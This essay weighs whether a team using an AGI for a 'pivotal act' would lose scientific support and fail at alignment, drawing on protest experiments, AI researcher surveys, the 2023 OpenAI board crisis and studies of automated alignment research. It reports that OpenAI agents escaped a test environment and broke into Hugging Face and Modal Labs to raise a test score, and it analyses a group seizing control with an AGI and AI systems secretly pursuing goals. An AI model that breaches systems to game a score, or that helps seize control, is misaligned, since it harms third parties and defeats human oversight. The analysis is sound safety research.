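Research money and permission to work also depend on the public, and extreme activism can reduce public support for a cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia. Participants judged movements with differing politics, from animal rights to opposition to abortion, whose members either protested mildly or took extreme action such as blocking highways and vandalising property. Extreme action reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, it also reduced support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of participants' prior views on the issue. Participants judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and identified with them less.

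This is the best experimental evidence for van Merwijk's view, since it shows contempt for people spreading to their idea. But most causes have more than one group working for them, and adding a second group changes the result. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 American participants. Participants first read about one group, whose tactics and aims the experimenters varied, and then all read the same description of a second, peaceful group with a similar cause.

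In the first experiment, on animal rights, violent or destructive tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, while support for the peaceful group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second, on climate change, support for the peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale, and willingness to act on its behalf, by signing a petition or attending an event, rose from 48.9 to 53.1. The gains in support were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and in the first experiment the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The peaceful group gained support because it looked more reasonable and was easier to identify with when contrasted with the radicals. Support for the wider cause didn't fall in either experiment.

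The two papers share two authors. Their findings are compatible if people shift their sympathy to a respectable alternative when there is one. That explanation is plausible but unproven. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favoured a contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They think the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were the same.

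Later studies mostly point the same way. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave made-up newspaper articles about environmental protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The articles described two protest groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. In the British experiment, the peaceful group gained support when contrasted with a violent one. In the American experiment it didn't, but the violent group lost support, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly.

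Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London in November 2022 (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, and supported it more. The survey can't rule out other causes, but it shows the pattern outside an experiment. In two newer experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, Nylund and colleagues found that extreme tactics could alienate the public from the activists, but found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025).

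The American civil rights movement offers a historical parallel. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to seven of its organisations between 1952 and 1970, and Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his findings as evidence that radicals helped the moderates. Such data cannot establish that the radicals caused the moderates' gains, since moderates' success in winning attention may also lead radicals to turn to harsher methods.

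None of this research studied anything close to the scale of a pivotal act. The most extreme actions in it were throwing bottles, frightening diners and calling for violence against farmers, and the participants were members of the public who answered a questionnaire, usually minutes later. Nobody knows whether a contrast effect of four points on a hundred-point scale would persist after an act that most people regarded as terrorism. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that people automatically blame everyone who shares a group's aims for what the group does.

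### What decides whether the blame spreads

The clearest difference between the fields that escaped and those that suffered is whether colleagues could separate themselves from the culprit. Geneticists did so within days of He's announcement, and could point to an agreed standard that he had plainly broken. Alignment researchers at universities and rival companies could easily do the same if they had known nothing of the plan, but it would be very hard if the group included most of the leading people in the field. Alignment research is still small enough for that to be a real possibility, and the public would then have no respectable moderates to prefer.

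The more firmly other researchers condemn the group, the better they protect their field, but the less willing they will be to work with the people who now control the only AGI. The team could therefore end up as isolated as van Merwijk feared, even if alignment research flourished elsewhere. Whether that counts as backfiring depends on whether the outsiders' results still reach the team, as published results usually would.

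Visible success also seems to help. Earth Island Journal's *Impact of Last Year’s Rouge Ocean Fertilization Experiment Still Unclear* (2014) reported that abundant salmon runs after the iron release were helping the Haida group in its "uphill battle to regain legitimacy", although nobody had established that the iron was responsible. Many Americans credited the atomic bomb with ending the war. He Jiankui had nothing comparable to show, because the twins had never needed his help. The benefit of a pivotal act would be hard to see, because it is a catastrophe that doesn't happen, and people who had never believed in the catastrophe would see only the damage.

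State backing may matter most. The physicists' government paid them, honoured them and took responsibility for the decision, while governments opposed He Jiankui and the founders of Make Sunsets. A group that acts unilaterally gives up this protection by definition. But the physicists' case was also the only one with a visible success and a wartime public, so we cannot tell from four cases which of these factors made the difference.

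On this evidence, the first of van Merwijk's three predictions, that scientists would condemn the group, is close to certain, and the condemnation would probably be permanent. The evidence for the other two is much weaker. These cases don't justify calling it "almost inevitable" that contempt would spread to the whole subject, let alone that outside researchers would begin a lasting boycott. If most of the field is visibly innocent, a probability well below one half seems more reasonable.

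One strong reason to go higher is that the culprits in these cases did not destroy other scientists' work. He did not wreck anyone's laboratory, and the physicists of Los Alamos did not confiscate their colleagues' cyclotrons. A group that burned all GPUs would end the careers of a large share of the world's machine learning researchers, who are also the people best qualified to help with alignment. They would have a personal grievance, and they might not care much which alignment researchers had been in on the plan.

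## How has support for AI safety responded to drastic acts so far?

Genetics and geoengineering are only analogies for AI, but AI has had its own upheavals since van Merwijk made his prediction in 2022. OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, people worried about AI have threatened and attacked those who build it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. Whether any of these events hurt alignment research depends partly on how much support the field had beforehand.

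### Present support

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences since 2016, when 49 per cent of them wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 69 per cent, and DailyAI reports about 70 per cent for 2023. The latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found 72 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Most of the rise came before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject.

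Respondents were split on the pace of AI progress, even though many wanted more safety research. In the latest round, 34 per cent preferred faster development over the next five years, 34 per cent preferred slower, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to.

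The support may also be shallow. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked for their greatest worry. About 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use. O’Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and they criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on it. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can want more alignment research without ranking it first. But approving of safety research in a questionnaire requires no commitment, and AI Impacts defined the term broadly enough to include policy research.

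The field has firmer backing among prominent scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell were on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to it. Policy institutes also take once-fringe scenarios seriously. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge group published a working paper on what would follow if automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better and better successors (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

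Employees of the leading companies have become more outspoken too. In June 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees had signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies over risks. Six of them withheld their names. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 267 of the signatures on it are anonymous, less than a quarter of the total. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

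Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Fortune (2026) also lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind as signatories. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is a weaker request than a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), so many of their employees probably risked little by signing.

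Most Americans want AI kept under control. In one poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 47 per cent wanted to slow the development of powerful AI while people assess its safety, and another 30 per cent wanted to pause it (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

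None of these questions mentions alignment research, and the public's concern about AI has limits. Only 33 per cent of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. El Balad reports that 74 per cent have little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. A group that stopped everyone else's work would go further than most people want, and if it came from an AI company, it would start with very little public trust.

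Some scientists already fear centralised control of AI more than AI itself. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls it the biggest danger and thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He would see a group using an AGI to disarm its competitors as proof that he had been right.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

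In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose formal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, almost without warning. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Many people concluded that believers in AI risk had tried to stop OpenAI from moving too fast.

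The reasons that came out later were mostly about trust. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board appointed, wrote within days that it had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, blaming a breakdown in trust and finding that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In testimony made public in 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors, described a long memo in which he had accused Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. So safety played some part, but mainly because the directors did not believe what Altman told them about it.

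Almost at once, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats. The employees had a financial motive, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a very high price, but the directors had also given them no reason to side with the board.

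Much of the blame fell on effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' belief in it, and several newspapers described the dispute as a clash between that philosophy and business. But a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, of fraud only two weeks earlier, so nobody can say how much damage the board did by itself. Critics also complained, independently of the board's actions, that speculation about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critique of the AI Impacts survey, makes this complaint against effective altruism.

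The aftermath inside OpenAI was bad for alignment research. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and the company disbanded the "superalignment" team he had led with Jan Leike, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike resigned and complained that safety had come second to products. The team might have lost out to products in any case, but the failed dismissal had removed its most senior ally from the board. By June, however, Engadget reported growing scrutiny of OpenAI and listed the end of the safety team among the reasons. Some critics were now accusing the company of caring too little about safety, after others had accused the directors of caring too much.

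Elsewhere, the field seems not to have suffered. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of work. In AI Impacts' surveys, support for more safety research was about 70 per cent in October 2023, just before the dismissal, and 72 per cent in December 2024. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the episode. The surveys could have missed a brief dip in the fourteen months between them, but the second should have shown any lasting contempt for the whole subject of the kind van Merwijk predicted.

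### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay in their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that blocks the entrances of AI companies. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group expelled him, warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and condemned his actions.

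The most serious attack came in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a young man who had written about the danger of human extinction from AI and had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man had no role in the organisation. Some defenders of the industry blamed people who warn of extinction. Altman asked for calmer rhetoric but also wrote that fear of AI was justified. That same month, Yudkowsky published his essay against acting outside the law.

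No published poll seems to have asked the same question just before and just after either event, so their effect on support is unknown. Any loss of support did not stop people from organising. In July 2026, three months after a firebombing, protesters marched on the headquarters of major AI companies and asked their chief executives to promise a pause if all their competitors agreed to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes the marches as slightly surreal because some of the executives had already hinted that they agreed. Campaigners and company heads could therefore still treat each other as possible allies.

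This fits the experiments on radical action, in which moderates generally kept their support when people could tell them apart from extremists. Safety organisations made that easy by condemning the accused at once and, in Stop AI's case, reporting one of its own members to the police. It also helped that the accused were isolated individuals with no standing in alignment research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

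In July 2026, many of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

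The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to analyse its records and learned some of the technical details, but not who the attacker was. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and told the public the next day. Attribution therefore took about a week and depended on OpenAI's admission.

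OpenAI paused some of its training and shut down the research prototype involved. Altman said the incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded transparency and $100 million to help its users build defences. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August.

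"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's admission. The attack probably helped it gather signatures, but the letter is about automated AI research, and the organisations behind it had surely begun work earlier. People who work on AI risk disagreed about the letter's value. Astral Codex Ten called it a major landmark, while Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought it was too little, too late.

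In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Lieu cited the attack as one reason. thezvi supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* but points out that a large company could easily afford the maximum fine, about $20 million a day. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report incidents and create an emergency power to shut models down, but it would also permanently override state laws. Not all lawmakers treated the attack as urgent. When reporters asked Altman whether it had come up in his Capitol meetings, he said "not really". President Trump continued to oppose a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

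Many commentators interpreted the attack to fit what they already believed. The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little harm it had done. Astral Codex Ten compared this to dismissing a cancer because the first symptom is a mild cough. Delangue promoted the story as a success for openly available models, since one had helped with the analysis. Others called the incident an engineering failure with few implications for AI in general.

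Support for caution was nevertheless strong in the following months. By October, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers in which nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 per cent had preferred slower progress. The two surveys' samples and questions differ too much to measure the change, and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had also added to the alarm by October. But there is no sign that the attack turned researchers against safety work.

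Most critics blamed OpenAI for containing its agents badly and asked for more testing and oversight. They could have blamed safety work instead, because developers use cybersecurity tests like this one to find out how dangerous a model is. Virologists have faced similar blame for experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Alignment researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cause harm in pursuit of a goal, so the attack made their subject look more credible.

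### What carries over to a pivotal act

| | OpenAI board, 2023 | Threats and violence, 2025–26 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took the blame | The directors and effective altruism | The accused and, for some critics, people who warn of extinction | OpenAI |
| Did it reach alignment research? | Possibly inside OpenAI; no visible loss among researchers elsewhere | No measured loss | No; calls for safety work grew |
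| How long it lasted | Months, though critics of OpenAI's own safety record were prominent by mid-2024 | Unknown; campaigners were active again by July 2026 | Still part of the public debate in November 2026 |

None of these three cases was a pivotal act, because nobody stopped other developers from working or kept control of anything afterwards. The directors had legal authority and lost their power within days, the individuals achieved nothing, and OpenAI never intended the attack. The cases therefore can't show how scientists would respond to a group that had seized lasting control over their field.

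Rising alarm about AI also makes small losses of support hard to detect. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which would have increased support for safety research anyway. The board might have reduced support by several percentage points, which the general rise then offset. After a successful pivotal act, no such rise would offset the loss, because AI progress would stop and people might soon feel that the danger had passed.

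The cases show that alignment research can survive the disgrace of people associated with it, at least when they are few and their colleagues are free to disown them. That makes van Merwijk's third step, in which condemnation spreads from the group to the subject, only somewhat less likely, because these acts were so small.

The attack on Hugging Face also suggests a reaction that he did not consider. A pivotal act would probably involve an AI disabling other people's computers, so outsiders might at first think it was the same kind of accident, only much larger. Demand for research on controlling AI could then grow while the group became hated. Once people learned that the group had given the order, they would fear both the AI and its owners. Governments might then fund a great deal of alignment research and direct it at taking the AGI away from the group.

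Of these cases, the employees' revolt at OpenAI best supports van Merwijk. It is the only one in which a small group's decision directly threatened the work and wealth of many AI researchers, and more than nine in ten of the staff turned against the directors within days. The revolt ended once Altman was reinstated, but if a pivotal act destroyed researchers' hardware, they would have no such settlement.

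## Could a small, isolated team finish the alignment research?

In the fifth step of the argument, van Merwijk assumes that outside researchers stay away and predicts that the team would probably fail without them. In 2022, only other people, or software copies of people, could have replaced them. AI systems have since begun to do some alignment research, which changes what a small team could achieve.

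### The colleagues it would lose

In September 2025 about 620 people at 68 organisations worked full-time on technical AI safety, which covers alignment research and related subjects such as the security of AI systems. That was roughly twice as many people as in 2022. Nearly half worked for non-profits and about a fifth at universities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together employed only about 15 per cent, and smaller companies and government institutes employed the rest.

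These are rough estimates, based largely on organisations' websites. They leave out many Chinese groups and people who do similar work under another name, but they count one non-profit twice. No organisation in the count had more than about fifty such researchers, so a group that acted alone would exclude over nine-tenths of the field. Even if the big companies employ several times as many as were counted, most of the field would still work elsewhere.

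Academic science has limited power over alignment researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety research has moved to companies and non-profits, which have more computing power than universities and can work faster. Many researchers skip peer review and post their results on preprint servers or LessWrong. Much of the money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). If university departments turned against alignment research, it could continue as long as these donors kept funding it.

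The field also grew without academic respect. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The contempt van Merwijk feared would therefore return the field to conditions it has already survived, but the field would lose the newcomers that respectability has brought. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

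Some pivotal acts would deprive the team of most outside help even if scientists approved of them. Much alignment research now consists of training and testing AI models, which requires the same chips that "burn all GPUs" would destroy. Outsiders willing to help could then do little except theory, so the team would lose most of their help because of the act itself, not because of a backlash.

### What isolation did to scientists after 1914

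The First World War provides the best measurement of what happens when scientists lose contact with one another. In 1914, researchers in the Allied countries stopped exchanging results with those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott. They excluded Germans from all international conferences in 1919, from about 60 per cent in 1921 and 1922, and from about half in 1924 and 1925, and formally ended the boycott in June 1926.

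*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) combined two censuses of the world's university scientists with the papers in 160 leading journals. The share of references to recent work from the enemy camp in the First World War fell by about 85 per cent. References to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so most scientists probably did not know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it. Harvard's library normally received one German chemistry journal 26 days after publication. In 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it was still about 100.

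To see how this affected output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose subjects had relied heavily on the other camp's best papers before the war with those whose subjects had relied on research from home. General wartime disruption should have hurt both groups equally, but American biochemists, who had depended on Germany, published 33 per cent fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, who had not. The estimated loss for Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent, was 55 per cent. The results held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths.

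Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers hurt scientists about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The output of the more productive half of scientists fell by 5 to 15 times as many papers as that of the less productive half. MIRI thought that only an exceptionally able team could carry out its plan, and such a team would therefore have a lot to lose from isolation.

A loss of a third to a half is serious, but it slows research rather than stopping it. A small team could lose more than that, because each wartime camp still had thousands of scientists who could talk to one another, or less, because the wartime scientists suffered mainly from not knowing what others had found, and a disgraced team could still download every public paper. VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*, a summary by the same economists, adds that scientists also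 have to recognise the few papers that matter among millions, which is hard to learn without guidance from leading researchers. A team of experts would start with this skill but might lose it as the field moved on without them.

Isolated scientists can still make great discoveries. Werner Heisenberg worked out the first version of quantum mechanics in Germany in 1925, during the boycott of German scientists. But he had spent much of the preceding year in Copenhagen with Niels Bohr, and Denmark had been neutral in the First World War. A team that had just disarmed every other AI developer might not find neutral researchers to work with.

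### MIRI's private research

Alignment research has had a closed programme of its own, at MIRI. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that it would no longer share most of its new research by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI would release results only by explicit decision, because it feared that publishing them could help others build an uncontrolled superintelligence. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall. The programme was small. MIRI had gained three research staff since its late-2017 fundraiser and expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

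In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on its new research directions and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones.

This is a discouraging precedent, especially as MIRI was much less isolated than van Merwijk's team would be. It kept its own results private but could read everyone else's, consult anyone it liked and recruit openly. But secrecy may have had little to do with the outcome. MIRI had chosen an unusually difficult line of research, and nobody working in public has solved alignment either.

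MIRI's view of the problem is a better reason to expect a small team to fail. Nobody knows in advance which approaches will work, so the best way to find one is for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different ideas, most of which will lead nowhere. A handful of people can't search that widely. But MIRI's supporters have also complained that nearly everyone in the field relies on unrealistically optimistic assumptions. If they are right, losing today's outside researchers would do the team little harm, and the main damage would be the loss of better ones who might have joined later.

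### AI systems as colleagues

By 2026 AI systems could carry out that kind of search for some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to reduce in smaller AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results.

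For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised honesty from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

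For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150.

The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than these 28 people.

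In the same study, thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, which suggests that a team could manage without outsiders' suggestions, at least for problems of this kind. But all the agents had first read a survey of published research, and they relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published approach. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Stopping them from reading one another's results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, while cutting off the internet had no detectable effect. So the agents could replace some of the conversation among colleagues but still needed earlier researchers' published work. A boycott would leave that work available, though it would gradually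 go out of date.

After a pivotal act, the team would have to align a stronger AI using a weaker one it trusted. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and the test covered only the ten faults.

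### Research without a scoreboard

The agents could track their progress on all these tasks with a score, but most of the work left for the team after a pivotal act would have no such measure. There is no agreed test for whether an AI far more capable than people would remain safe when it runs without human direction. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude harder problems of this sort, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal.

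Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

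The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This impressed the reviewers, but they rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to understand.

The agents had started with reasonable ideas, often close to those of the human authors, but gave up on them after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

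The agents also handled criticism badly. They could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. A team could therefore have many AI reviewers and still fail to benefit from their criticism.

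Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. In a repeat of one experiment, an OpenAI model failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may well do better. Forecasts of what agents can't do have a poor record, even in this study. Before the experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

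Together, the two studies suggest that a few people can choose the questions and judge the answers while AI systems do most of the rest. That makes a small team much stronger than van Merwijk could have assumed in 2022, but also dependent on those few people's judgement.

### Who checks the work?

A team without outside critics must check its AI systems' alignment research itself. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such checks could fail disastrously even if the AI systems do not try to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

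Before switching on a new system, the developers must estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They can't test this by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. This task has no clear standard of success, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

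Training an AI to produce research that people approve of can make the problem worse, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some may be mistakes no human would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. Because copies of the same AI share their training, they can repeat an error throughout a large body of research. Suppose that three safety tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent, so a team that wrongly assumed the errors were independent could underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

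In most sciences, other researchers eventually expose mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, since the first sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous AI.

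Outsiders would help catch the team's errors because they make different mistakes. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. A referee then found a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year and a former student's help to repair it. A mistake in alignment research could be harder to detect, since mathematics has unusually clear standards of proof, and it could also endanger people.

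The team's members would be poor referees of their own work. They would all have agreed to the same drastic plan, and those who had second thoughts would probably have left. Alignment researchers already struggle to criticise one another. Transformer warns of groupthink in a field where funders, researchers and company employees often share offices, friends and partners. *What just happened?*, an essay by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a community that was afraid to criticise powerful people in public. The essayist admits to once voting down a critical post, probably for fear that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. The pressure to stay loyal would be far greater in a closed team facing hostility from the rest of the world.

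This argument is limited because outsiders do not always provide useful criticism. According to the same essay, the open field failed for years to challenge bad reasoning at AI companies. Hatred of the team might even help, since its enemies would have a strong reason to look for errors in any safety case it published. But that would not work if outsiders dismissed alignment research altogether and refused to read the safety case.

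Van Merwijk's "probably" still seems right for a team that gets no outside help. The main danger now is that the team would wrongly think it had finished and switch on an AI it could not control, rather than a shortage of people to do the work. That would be worse for the world than if the team made no progress and knew it.

### Copies of human researchers

In 2022, whole brain emulation was the main candidate for a replacement workforce, and van Merwijk doubted the team could manage without it. Emulations would avoid some of the problems of checking an AI's work, because a faithful copy of a trusted researcher should start with that person's values and judgement.

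Arbital's example of fifty emulated researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would provide 500,000 researcher-years of thought in one calendar year, about 800 times as much as the entire technical AI safety field provided in 2025. But their experiments would not speed up. A half-hour training run would feel like about seven months to them, so the emulations would be much more useful for theory than for testing AI models.

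The plan assumes that somebody can scan a human brain in enough detail, knows which details matter, and has computers powerful enough to run the copy. Science is still far from this. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and even a perfect wiring diagram would not show everything that determines how each cell behaves. The team would therefore need its AGI to do most of this work.

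Defenders of the idea could say that this is a concrete engineering task, the kind for which MIRI wanted to build a limited AGI. But the team would have to trust that AGI before having any emulations to help check the AGI's work. The team would also give the AGI access to working models of human minds, which could undermine Bensinger's precaution of using an AI with little ability to model people.

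A slightly inaccurate copy might think and talk normally at first but gradually become unstable or change its values. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would live through a century in under four days, leaving the team little time to notice. Copies of a few people would also share those people's blind spots, so they would be weaker critics than an equal number of strangers.

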